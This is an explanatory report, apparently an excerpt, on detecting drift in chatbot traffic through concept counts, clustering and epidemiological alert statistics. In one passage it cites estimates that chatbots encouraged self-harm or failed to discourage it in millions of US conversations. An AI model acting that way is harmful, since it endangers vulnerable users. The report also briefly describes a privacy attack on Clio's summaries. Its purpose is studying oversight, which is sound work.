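Suppose one message in 1,000 threatens someone. A labeller that catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else will flag 0.59% of messages, almost six times the true share. If the number of threats then doubles, the flagged share rises to only 0.68%. An overseer would see an increase of just 15%, because most of the flagged messages are false positives, which don't increase with the number of threats.

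*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in general form. If *f* is the false positive rate and θ is the concept's true share, false positives add a relative error of roughly *f*/θ, which grows without limit as the concept gets rarer. Missed cases reduce the count by the same proportion however rare the concept is. Anthropic put the share of conversations that broke its election rules at 0.002%. At that level, a labeller that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would produce five false cases for each real one.

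If the operator knows *r* and *f*, it can solve the equation for θ and remove the error:

θ = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The operator has to estimate *f* by checking labels by hand. In the example, a sample of 1,000 messages without threats would contain about five false positives on average, but it could easily contain seven. The operator would then estimate *f* at 0.7%, and the corrected share of threats would be negative.

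The rate of false positives depends on what people send, so an operator can't reliably compare one week's counts with another's. If the labeller sometimes mistakes dialogue from thrillers for real threats, the count of threats will rise in a month when many users write novels. The inputs have drifted towards fiction, but the count makes it look as though users are making more threats.

### How clusters mislead

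Clio's clusters introduce further errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) includes the guidance on reading the clusters that Anthropic gave the outside groups in its pilot.

Questions that force an answer can produce false findings. If the question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in each, however small. Anthropic gives the made-up example of a question about users' attitudes to running, which leads Claude to conclude that someone asking for book recommendations must prefer sitting still. A monitor that asked this question would report a growing dislike of exercise whenever more users asked for book recommendations. Anthropic recommends including an explicit option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering.

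Cluster titles also tend to make conversations sound more harmful than they are. The prompt for writing them slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harm, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to characterise a conversation. Ordinary legal guidance may therefore appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". Leaning towards flagging too much is sensible for early warning, but it makes a cluster's title weak evidence about a typical conversation inside it.

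When Anthropic's staff checked clusters by hand for the original Clio paper, about 3% of conversations were not clearly described by their cluster. That is a good result, but it covers only questions about a conversation's topic. The paper did not validate questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which an overseer would often want to ask.

Cluster sizes are even less reliable. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a difference in size may be due to chance. Clio also merges clusters that are too small to report, which can put unrelated activities under one title. And it assigns each conversation to a single cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations in its consumer app span several topics. If a user asks for a birthday poem and then mentions feeling suicidal, the conversation might be counted only under poems. Asking a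 separate yes-or-no question about each topic would count it under both.

For these reasons, Anthropic advises researchers to measure prevalence with categorical classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers, and to use open-ended clusters only to learn what each category contains. A drift monitor following this advice would count inputs against a fixed list of concepts and use clustering to find candidates to add to the list.

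Categorical classifiers need checking too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorted conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into asking, doing and expressing, and one of its authors labelled 194 of them by hand to check the classifier. The classifier did well on asking and doing. It found 78% of the conversations the author had labelled as expressing, but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there. It therefore counted about 2.2 times as many expressing conversations as the author did (0.78 / 0.35).

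The usual remedy is to read some of the inputs and reword the question, but privacy rules make this difficult. Anthropic reports that its own teams refine their questions over weeks, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

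### False drift from a new labeller

AI companies replace their models every few months, so a monitor that runs for a year will probably change its labeller at least once. In the threats example, suppose a new labeller still catches 90% of threats but wrongly flags 1% of other messages instead of 0.5%. The measured share rises from 0.59% to 1.09%, an increase of 85%, even though users' behaviour hasn't changed. With the old labeller, a real doubling of threats would raise the measured share by only 15%.

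A check of overall accuracy may not reveal the change, because new errors can be offset by new correct answers. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports a test in which Google's Gemini classified twelve maths tasks, then classified them again seven weeks later, after Google had updated the model. Gemini got the same number right both times, although three tasks went from right to wrong and three others from wrong to right. Twelve tasks are very few, and a model can answer differently on two runs without any update.

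An operator can check whether a shift in concept counts comes from the inputs or from a new version of the labeller by re-labelling an old sample with the new version. For example, suppose the operator changes labellers between March and April, and the share of messages asking for legal advice rises from 2% to 3%. The operator can then run both labellers on a sample from each month.

| | Old labeller | New labeller |
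|---|---|---|
| March messages | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| April messages | 2.1% | 3.0% |

In the first row, the new labeller's figure is 0.8 percentage points higher for the same messages, so that part of the rise is false drift. In the second column, April is 0.2 points higher than March with the same labeller. With 10,000 messages in each sample, the standard error of that monthly difference is about 0.24 points, so this remaining rise could easily be chance. With 100,000 messages in each, the standard error would be under 0.08 points, and the rise would probably be real.

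The old labeller's result for April is a useful check, and here it also shows a small rise. If it had been 2.9%, the two labellers' results would conflict about what changed in April, perhaps because only one labeller counts a new kind of request as legal advice. Someone would then have to read the messages. The same procedure works when the question is reworded.

The main difficulty is that the operator needs the March messages, which it may have promised to delete. Testing on a public collection such as WildChat can show that a new labeller behaves differently from the old one, but not how large the difference is on the operator's own traffic.

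Changes to the list of concepts need a different safeguard. *Toward AI epidemiology* proposes marking every record with the version of the categories in use at the time, and noting which earlier category each new one came from. An operator that splits "legal advice" into tenancy questions and other legal questions can then add the two counts together to continue the old series. This doesn't help when the labeller changes but the category names stay the same.

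Keeping the same labeller throughout does not fully solve the problem either. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 language models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, many of the form "group A's texts have more of this property than group B's". A drift alert makes the same kind of comparison between last month's messages and this month's. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, although a single model and prompt labelled both groups each time. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one, and error rates approached 70% for results near the threshold of statistical significance.

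Current models are better labellers than those of 2025, so the 31% is probably too high for a monitor built today. But Baumann and colleagues found that a model's performance on a task accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21% for the nature of the task. Small shifts in subtle concepts will probably remain risky to measure, and early signs of drift are usually small. Human labels helped a good deal. With just 100 of them and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%.

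In the same study, someone who wanted a particular answer could have hidden 98% of the true differences by choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts. This matters to outside overseers because an operator that wants to report no drift could do the same. The operator should therefore choose and announce its labelling model and questions before it sees the results.

### False drift from a new sample

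A change in sampling can also look like a change in use. Until 2026, Anthropic's reports on the economic uses of Claude each used a sample from seven days. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) instead samples conversations from every day. In the daily data, personal use makes up about 35% of chats on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. With this pattern, an operator that switched from sampling weekdays to sampling the whole week would see personal use rise from about 35% to about 39% with no change in its users. The report also records a real change in use. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

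Real trends in sensitive concepts are often hard to explain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. Among chats that users had submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential to do so rose, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic had released two new models around then, but the kind of people who send feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model. Re-labelling the chats wouldn't identify the cause, because the doubt is about whose conversations were in the sample.

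### What happened when hospitals changed their codes

In October 2015, US hospitals and doctors switched almost instantaneously from one official list of diagnosis codes, ICD-9-CM, with about 14,600 codes, to another, ICD-10-CM, with about 71,500. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) tracks insurance claims for more than 18 million people across the change.

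Researchers and insurers use systems to group the 71,500 codes into categories, since there are too many to analyse one by one. In two of the three systems that Ellis and colleagues examined, about one category in six rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch. One system showed heart attacks rising by 131.5%, while another showed no meaningful change for the same patients over the same months. The first had just begun to count a milder type of heart attack that the second had always included.

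The third system has only 19 broad categories, and none moved by as much as 20%. An operator can use broad categories like these as a quick test for false drift. If "asks for legal advice" doubles but the broader category containing it is flat, messages have probably moved between headings, and the operator should suspect the labelling first. The test isn't conclusive, since a real increase in a rare concept would also barely move a broad category.

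In about 9% of the categories in the two finer systems, the switch also altered the trend over the following two years by 20% or more. Comparing only the months just before and after such a switch would miss these later effects.

When cause-of-death codes change, statisticians adjust for the change with a comparability ratio, which is the number of deaths in a category under the new codes divided by the number it would have had under the old ones. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* estimated these ratios for three countries that adopted the same international revision. For blood diseases, the ratio was 0.54 in the Netherlands and 0.89 in Italy, while Canada had no significant break. The effect of a new codebook evidently depends on who applies it and what they apply it to. An AI operator should therefore measure the effect of a new labeller on its own traffic rather than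 use another company's figure.

### What minimum sizes hide

Clio reports a cluster only if it meets minimum counts of both conversations and accounts. This protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it can also hide an outbreak of misuse in its early stages, when it consists of only a few unusual conversations.

Suppose a service has ten million conversations a week, and the operator analyses one in every hundred with a minimum cluster size of 50. A new scam appears in 200 conversations in the first week and doubles every week. For simplicity, assume that Clio puts all the sampled scam conversations in a single cluster.

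| Week | Scam conversations | Expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 |
| 3 | 800 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 32 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 64 |

The scam first appears in the reported counts in week 6, after 6,200 earlier scam conversations. Without a minimum, an overseer could have seen the count go from 4 to 8 to 16 and started investigating in week 4. Each doubling of the minimum delays detection by another week. A larger sample would shorten the delay. If the operator analysed one conversation in ten, the expected count would reach 80 in week 3.

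The minimum number of accounts can cause a longer delay. If ten people run the scam, their cluster may never reach that minimum, however many conversations they have. Anthropic can drop the size limits when it runs Clio for safety purposes, but an outside overseer who receives only the ordinary output would not learn of the scam.

A fixed list of concepts doesn't avoid the problem, because an operator that protects privacy will also withhold small counts for the concepts on it. Readers can sometimes work out a withheld number from the published ones. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration.

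### Whether the summaries leak

Operators accept these delays because summaries of conversations can reveal private facts. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted traceable strings such as email addresses in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted from conversations, strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Setting a minimum cluster size of 25 and using software to blank out identifying text reduced the leaks to zero, but also cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. The software's rules included patterns for the planted strings, so the zero is weak evidence that these measures would stop other leaks. The loss of clusters is more informative for anyone hoping to detect small groups.

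Clio has more layers of protection than this, but the evidence on how well they work is mixed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports extracting private medical facts from up to 65% of artificial test chats in a local copy of Clio. However, when Anthropic gave a privacy lab at Imperial College London two weeks with the clusters from its 2026 pilot, the lab could not reidentify any users. The lab did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially, which will further delay when new clusters appear.

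Anthropic acknowledged the risk that Annamalai and colleagues described but questioned how feasible such an attack would be. It has argued publicly that outsiders learn a study's dates only afterwards, and that each study randomly samples a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out people close to the outside researchers, who could know a study's design in advance.

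These findings are compatible. The audit is good evidence that one particular release was safe, while the 65% is the best result under laboratory conditions. But a drift monitor would have less of the protection that Anthropic describes, because it repeats the same questions every week and everyone knows when the next sample is due. Anthropic says it would revisit part of its privacy analysis if it began supporting studies that follow users over time.

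### Differential privacy and small counts

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of layers of precautions. A method is differentially private if adding or removing one conversation has only a limited effect on the probability of each possible result, so someone who sees the result can learn little about whether that conversation was in the data. More precisely, the probability of any result may change by a factor of at most *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and smaller values of ε give stronger privacy.

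*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that does what Clio does, but with this guarantee. The system adds random noise to each cluster's size and omits any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold. The noise is an integer *x* with probability proportional to *e*^(−ε|*x*|). With ε = 1, its standard deviation is about 1.4. In the scam example, a rise from 8 conversations to 16 would still be visible despite noise of that size.

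Urania loses far more in forming the clusters, because the positions of their centres also have to be private. When Liu and colleagues lowered the ε for clustering from 10 to 2 on a public collection of chats, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics preserved fell from 72% to 8%. They could not tell which topics disappeared, but small and unusual ones are the most likely. Even at ε = 10, the formal privacy guarantee is weak, since *e*^10 is about 22,000.

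Weak privacy guarantees seem to protect data better in practice than their formal bounds imply. In *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy research blog, Ted notes that even with ε = 25, Urania resisted the attack on Clio much better than Clio did. He also thinks Clio may not need differential privacy, partly because Anthropic was not sharing its data publicly. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic has released the aggregate results of its pilot.

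An operator with a fixed list of concepts does not need private clustering, because the list is public from the start and only the counts need noise. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a similar system that Google uses for its Recorder app, in which a language model assigns structured labels to the app's data and analysts receive differentially private counts.

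If one message can count towards several concepts, the noise on every count has to grow in proportion to the maximum number of concepts per message. With up to five concepts per message and ε still at 1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 7, which makes a rise from 8 to 16 hard to detect.

The other limit is that Urania protects single conversations rather than people. Someone who has 20 conversations about an illness could add 20 to a count, and hiding that person's presence would require noise with a standard deviation of about 28. Users who return every week add more conversations each time, and Liu and colleagues say that extending their method to a continuous stream of new conversations is an open problem.

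## Deciding what normal traffic looks like

A day's concept count means little without a baseline. Health agencies estimate baselines in several ways, and the simplest needs little more than a week of data.

### Baselines from the past week

The Early Aberration Reporting System, or EARS, began as a way to watch for bioterrorism at large public events. According to the CDC's page on the *Early Aberration Reporting System*, it grew into a standard tool after September 2001. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, give the formulas for its three best-known statistics:

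C1(*t*) = (*Y*(*t*) − *m*₁) / *s*₁

C2(*t*) = (*Y*(*t*) − *m*₂) / *s*₂

C3(*t*) = max[0, C2(*t*) − 1] + max[0, C2(*t* − 1) − 1] + max[0, C2(*t* − 2) − 1]

Here *Y*(*t*) is the count on day *t*. For C1, *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts on the seven days before day *t*. C2 uses the seven days ending three days before day *t*, which leaves a gap of two days. C3 subtracts one from each of the last three values of C2, then adds up the results, ignoring any that are negative. EARS raises an alert when C1 or C2 exceeds 3, or when C3 exceeds 2.

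Suppose a chatbot received 40, 44, 38, 41, 43, 39 and 42 requests for legal advice over the past seven days. The mean is 41. The squared distances from the mean add up to 28, so the standard deviation is √(28/6), or about 2.16. C1 exceeds 3 when today's count is above 41 + 3 × 2.16, or about 47.5, so it would take at least 48 requests to raise an alert.

The gap in C2 keeps the first days of an outbreak out of the baseline. Suppose there are 46, 47 and 49 requests over the next three days. C1 never raises an alert, because each high count enters its window a day later and increases both the mean and the standard deviation. By the third day, C1 is only 2.0. C2 still compares the 49 with the original seven days, so its value is 8/2.16, or 3.7, and it raises an alert.

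C3 is meant to catch smaller rises that last. If C2 is 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 on three successive days, it stays well below 3, but C3 reaches 2.4 (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9).

### What a short window misses

The seven counts in the example are the whole numbers from 38 to 44 in shuffled order. In ascending order they would rise by one request a day, with the same mean and standard deviation. The next count in that sequence, 45, is 4 above the mean, so C1 is 4/2.16, or 1.85. C2's window lies two days further back, so today's count is 6 above the window's mean and C2 is 2.78. Doubling the slope doubles both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so a straight-line rise without noise never brings C1 or C2 to 3, whatever its slope.

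C3 does catch a steady rise with no noise, because 3 × (2.78 − 1) is about 5.3, but the noise in real counts hides a slow one. If requests for legal advice grew by one every ten days, with the same day-to-day variation as before, the growth would add less than 0.3 to a typical C2. The count would climb from 41 to about 77 in a year, and none of the three statistics would have much chance of detecting the rise at any point.

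A different problem arises when a count jumps overnight and stays at its new level. C2 raises an alert for three days. On the fourth day the window contains one day at the new level, and (ignoring noise) C2 can't be higher than 6/√7, or 2.27, however large the jump was, so the alert stops. C3 stops alerting two days later. A team that was away for a long weekend could return to find no active alert even though the count had tripled.

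Seven days are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If counts are normally distributed and their mean and standard deviation are known exactly, a count will be more than three standard deviations above the mean about one day in 740. When both are estimated from seven days, C1 exceeds 3 about one day in 65.

In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) tried to improve C2 while keeping it simple. They lengthened the window to 28 days, compared weekdays only with weekdays, adjusted for total visits, and set a minimum standard deviation of 1. The minimum matters most for rare syndromes. After a week with no cases, the standard deviation is zero, and if the software substitutes 0.2, a single case is five standard deviations above the mean. In data from military clinics, the four changes together doubled the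 share of artificial outbreaks that C2 detected at the same alert rate.

According to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, New York City tested the same changes and kept only the last two, because a longer window and separate weekdays hardly improved its expected counts. Expected counts may have been the wrong measure for judging the window. Tokars and colleagues also found that using 28 days of data did not improve expected counts. The gain came from a steadier standard deviation, which New York's measure would not have captured.

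### Moving and frozen baselines

All the EARS baselines move forward each day. An operator can instead freeze a baseline, taking it once from a fixed period and keeping it. If the original seven days were frozen, the slow growth in legal requests would push the average count past 47.5 after 65 days, and a lasting jump would keep raising alerts until someone dealt with it. The embedding monitor on the design platform had a frozen baseline, which is why its divergence stayed high after the fifth week.

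A frozen baseline goes out of date. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) traces topics in the public WildChat collection. Writing often made up a third to a half of monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024. In 2025 another category overtook it, growing from 34% of conversations in January to 60% in June. By then, nearly every count would have been abnormal against a baseline frozen in 2023, so an overseer would have learned nothing from one more alert.

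Operators can run both kinds of baseline side by side, using the moving one to catch sudden changes and the frozen one to catch slow ones. Someone then has to decide when to replace the frozen baseline, which is useful because they can first ask whether the new level is acceptable. With only a moving baseline, any new level that lasts ten days is treated as normal, whether or not anyone has looked at it.

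### Baselines from past years

With several years of data, an agency can compare this week with the same time of year in the past. England's public health agency did this for laboratory-confirmed infections with a method called Farrington Flexible, which Noufaily and colleagues describe. It usually takes the most recent five years of weekly counts and fits

log *μ* = *θ* + *βt* + *δ*,

where *μ* is the expected count in week *t*, *θ* sets the general level, *β* is a steady trend, and *δ* is a seasonal adjustment that takes one of ten values depending on the part of the year. The variance is a multiple of *μ*, so busier weeks can vary more. From the fitted model the method computes an upper limit *U* for the current week and scores the observed count *y* as

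(*y* − *μ*) / (*U* − *μ*).

A score of 1 or more raises an alert. If the model predicts 40 cases and the upper limit is 55, a count of 52 scores 0.8.

Past years may contain outbreaks. A wave of scams last March would raise the number expected this March and could hide a second wave. Farrington Flexible therefore fits the model twice, giving less weight in the second fit to past weeks that were far above the first. The cut-off is a standardised distance of 2.58, which ordinary variation would exceed in about one week out of 200.

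Down-weighting works for outbreaks that stand out from the weeks around them, but not for steady growth, which the model treats as part of the trend. If requests for fake reviews have grown by 20% a year, the model forecasts another 20% growth and raises no alert when it happens. That is sensible for forecasting, but an overseer might consider the trend itself to be the problem.

RAMMIE, which stands for "rising activity, multi-level mixed effects, indicator emphasis", is the method England's agency built for daily syndromic data. Morbey (2016), in *Beyond aberration detection*, gives the model as

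log *μ* = log(total) + *β*₀ + *β*₁*X* + *u* + *v*.

The total is all activity that day, such as all calls to the health line. *X* stands for the day of the week, the month, public holidays and known large changes, while *u* and *v* allow for differences between regions and local areas. The agency refitted the model every eight weeks on all available data. RAMMIE has two alert thresholds, one for counts that are high for the time of year and one for significant rises over the past two weeks, so it gets some of the benefits of both a long and a short baseline. In simulations by Noufaily and colleagues, RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days before Farrington Flexible, with somewhat more false alarms. RAMMIE originally had no trend term, and false alarms became much more common for some syndromes whose counts were growing steadily.

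The variables for known changes are especially useful for AI. Morbey's examples are a change in coding practice and the introduction of a rotavirus vaccine in July 2013, after which a lower count of stomach complaints was normal. An AI operator could add a variable for the date it changed labellers, after measuring the effect by re-labelling old messages. A variable for the release of a new model is riskier, because everything that changed on that date would count as normal, including any new misuse the model made possible.

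AI operators rarely have the history these methods need. ChatGPT launched in 2022, so even its records don't yet cover five years, and last year's users and models may be a poor guide to this year's. Health agencies had a milder form of this problem. The US surveillance system ESSENCE left out long seasonal terms even where it had enough data, because year-to-year changes in coding, computer systems, behaviour and weather made those terms less reliable (Burkom, Elbert and colleagues, 2008, *Developments in the Roles, Features, and Evaluation of Alerting Algorithms*).

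### Weekly cycles, seasons and sudden events

Counts can have strong weekly cycles. In England, calls to the health line roughly double at weekends, when ordinary family doctors are closed, and those doctors are then busiest on Mondays. AI use varies similarly. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) reports that students used the assistant Syntea most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays, with a daily peak around 11 a.m.

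A weekly cycle can hide large increases in traffic when the baseline is a seven-day window. Suppose people ask a chatbot for help with work emails 50 times on each weekday and 20 times on each day of the weekend. The mean is 41.4 and the standard deviation is 14.6, almost all of it due to the cycle. C1's threshold is then about 85 every day, so requests on a Saturday could quadruple without an alert. Comparing weekend days only with other weekend days solves this, though it takes longer to gather enough of them. Tokars and colleagues found in hospital emergency room data that splitting the week can make detection slightly worse where the cycle is weak, because the comparison days are then further in the past.

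Longer cycles depend on what people use the system for. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports that questions rose before midterm and final exams and fell during the autumn break. In an operating systems course, students barely used the assistant for most of the term, then sent several hundred questions shortly before exams. A 28-day baseline would make every exam season look abnormal. An operator with an exam calendar could include it in the model, as RAMMIE does with public holidays.

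Outages also distort baselines. When a clinic's computers fail, a surveillance system may record zeros for a week, and the first normal day afterwards looks like a surge. To prevent this, ESSENCE treats a run of *M* zeros as missing data when *q* to the power *M* is below 0.01, where *q* is the fraction of the other baseline days that are zeros. If one day in ten is a zero, a run of three counts as missing, but if half of all days are zeros, the run must last seven days. The same rule would work for a chatbot whose labeller had stopped running.

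News events and product launches don't recur on a schedule. A film about a poisoning could double the number of questions about toxins overnight, and data from earlier years wouldn't predict it. To keep such a spike from distorting later baselines, ESSENCE replaces any count outside its alert limits with the nearest limit before refitting the model. Launches are easier to handle because the operator sets the date and can release the new feature to a tenth of accounts first. The remaining accounts then provide a baseline for the same days, with the same news and weekday effects. If questions about toxins rise in both groups, the cause is probably outside the product.

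### False alarms that depend on the season

Even with a good estimate of the expected count, a monitor's false alarm rate may vary widely over the year. Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues (2007), in *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks*, tested five standard models on 12 years of respiratory visits to a children's emergency room. When they set the models to average about one false alarm a week, four of the five raised the fewest in June and July and many more in winter.

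The main reason is that those four models add the same margin to the expected count all year, while visits vary more in winter. Suppose the count of homework questions has a standard deviation of 4 in term time and 2 in the summer, and an operator sets the threshold 9 above the expected count all year. In term time, that is 2.25 standard deviations, which a normally distributed count exceeds on about one day in 80. In summer it is 4.5 standard deviations, so false alarms almost never happen, but a real rise has to be far larger than the usual variation to raise an alert. The fifth model assumed that the variance equals the mean, but in the hospital's data the variance ranged from about the mean to more than three times the mean, depending on the time of year.

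Wieland and colleagues model the variance separately. They first fit the expected count using the trend, the day of the year and the day of the week. They then fit the squared errors of that model in the same way, which gives an expected variance for each day. The threshold is the expected count plus a chosen multiple of that day's standard deviation. With this method, they found no sign that the false alarm rate depended on the weekday, month or year.

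This would help an overseer with limited time, because alerts with the same label would be equally unusual in January and July. But Wieland and colleagues trained their model on six years of data and expected it to be of limited use for rare or sporadic syndromes. An AI operator can at least plot past alerts by month and weekday. If most fall on Mondays, the baseline for Mondays is probably wrong.

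### Why a share needs a denominator

Growth in users raises counts even when there is no drift. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. If the share was 0.15% throughout, the number of users having such conversations each week rose from 210,000 to nearly 1.3 million.

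The usual remedy is to compare shares, or to scale the expected count by the day's total, as Tokars and colleagues did:

expected count = today's total × (concept count over the baseline days / total over the baseline days).

In the legal-advice example, suppose the chatbot received 1,000 messages on each of the seven days, and 287 of those 7,000 messages asked for legal advice. If 1,200 messages arrive today, the expected count is 1,200 × 287/7,000, or 49.2. A count of 48, which would have raised an alert before, is now slightly below normal.

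The denominator for a concept's count has to rise and fall with that count for reasons unrelated to harm. Burkom and colleagues found that dividing counts of rashes by an unrelated random series made outbreaks harder to detect than using the counts alone. Total visits were almost always the best denominator. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the total number of messages of the same kind. If the operator adds image generation and total requests double while text traffic stays the same, each text concept's share of all requests will halve.

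Tracking only shares can also hide harm. Suppose 500 accounts use a chatbot to run scams, and the number of ordinary users then triples. The share of messages about scams falls by about two-thirds, but the scams have as many victims as before. The overseer needs the share to tell whether use of the system has changed, and the number of messages to tell how many people may be affected.

The number of harmful conversations can rise while their share falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to a third. These figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's data to every other chatbot. They also assume that the share of users who raised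 the subject each week stayed at 0.15%, so they could not have revealed any input drift.

New users may also differ from old ones. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds that overall trends in how people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot reflected differences between people who started at different times, not changes in individual users' behaviour. An operator can check for this by calculating a concept's share separately for accounts that joined in each quarter. If the share is flat within every group but rises overall, the service is attracting different people. That could still matter for safety, but it calls for a different response than a change in existing users' behaviour.

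### Epidemic methods on AI incident reports

Incident reports usually lack denominators and depend on what journalists choose to cover. Abraham and colleagues tested whether epidemic methods could make up for this. For self-driving cars, they had two records, the media-based AI Incident Database and the collision reports that California requires. They standardised the monthly counts in each record, then used the level and recent trend to sort every month into one of their six phases, such as "rapid expansion".

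The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The correlation between the monthly counts was also weak, at 0.123, and was not statistically significant even after allowing for reporting delays of up to six months.

Part of the disagreement was unavoidable because the media-based record had no incidents in 54% of the months. The method labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never appeared in the California record. The remaining months also matched poorly. A statistical test for abrupt changes found five in the California data, only two of which appeared in the media data.

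California also requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive, which allowed Abraham and colleagues to calculate a rate. Media-reported incidents were flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. They had no such record for deepfakes, so they used the popularity of eight software projects as a stand-in. After adjusting for that and for media attention, they placed the main rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, but nobody can check that date against an independent record.

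Concept counts are a better starting point than incident reports because the operator has every input and knows the total. An outside overseer who has only public reports is in much the same position as Abraham and colleagues, and a more elaborate baseline won't change that. They conclude that experts who know the industry should determine the phases, using the statistics as one of several sources.

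### Starting with no history

A new deployment has no past traffic to compare with. Health agencies have often faced this problem. At the 2012 London Olympics, for example, England's Real Time Syndromic Surveillance Team (2013) had several years of data for two of its systems but very little for two new ones. For a new system in rural China, *Evaluation of Outbreak Detection Performance Using Multi-Stream Syndromic Surveillance for Influenza-Like Illness* used EARS because less than two years of background data were available. Two of the EARS methods, C1 and C2, can start on the eighth and tenth days, respectively.

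An operator that doesn't want to wait can use a method that learns from a small calibration set, or start with a guess based on a trial release or an earlier product. Expressing the guess as shares of traffic makes the size of the audience matter less. Burkom and colleagues recommend replacing such guesses after four to six weeks of real data, and warn that badly wrong starting values can impair some forecasting methods for months. ESSENCE's regression model, which includes weekday and holiday effects, needs at least eight weeks of data.

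The first weeks of traffic may not be typical, because early users are often curious or testing the system's limits. An operator that freezes its baseline in the first month may treat an unusual amount of probing as normal, and later misuse would then have to exceed that level before anyone noticed. It would be safer to keep the baseline provisional until each concept's share of traffic has settled.

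For the most serious concepts, an operator can do without a baseline at first. If a chatbot receives three requests a week for help making a nerve agent, someone can read all three. Reading them can also catch misuse that has been going on since the system launched, which a baseline can't. Wieland and colleagues note that training data must be free of the kind of outbreak a monitor is supposed to detect. If the baseline already includes misuse, the count will look normal for as long as the misuse continues at the same rate.

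## Alert thresholds and false alarms across many concepts

Suppose a chatbot receives an average of 100 requests for legal advice a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the daily counts are independent and normally distributed. If the operator sets the alert threshold at 130, three standard deviations above the mean, ordinary variation will push the count above it on about one day in 741. If nothing changes, the monitor will therefore run for an average of 741 days before its first false alarm, a figure called its average run length.

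Now suppose the average rises to 110 and stays there. The threshold is two standard deviations above the new average, so each day has a 2.3% chance of an alert, and the detection delay averages 44 days. Lowering the threshold to 120 would cut the delay to about 6 days, but the average run length would fall to 44 days.

### Adding up small rises

A daily test is slow to find a small rise because each test uses only one day's data. Ten days at 110 are much stronger evidence than one. The standard deviation of a ten-day average is 10/√10, or about 3.2, so a ten-day average of 110 is more than three standard deviations above normal. But the operator doesn't know when a rise will begin, so they don't know which days to average.

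The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, gets around this by keeping a running total that can't fall below zero. Let *z*(*t*) be the number of standard deviations by which day *t*'s count exceeds its expected value. Then

*S*(*t*) = max[0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*].

The total starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alert when it exceeds a threshold *h*. The constant *k* is usually half the rise the operator wants to detect, so for a rise of one standard deviation it is 0.5. When nothing has changed, *z* averages zero and the total tends to fall by *k* a day until it reaches zero. After a lasting rise of more than *k*, the total tends to climb.

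For example, suppose *h* is 4.77 and the next eight counts are 112, 104, 115, 109, 113, 107, 116 and 113. The values of *S* are 0.7, 0.6, 1.6, 2.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.1 and 4.9, so the alert comes on the eighth day, although every count was well below 130.

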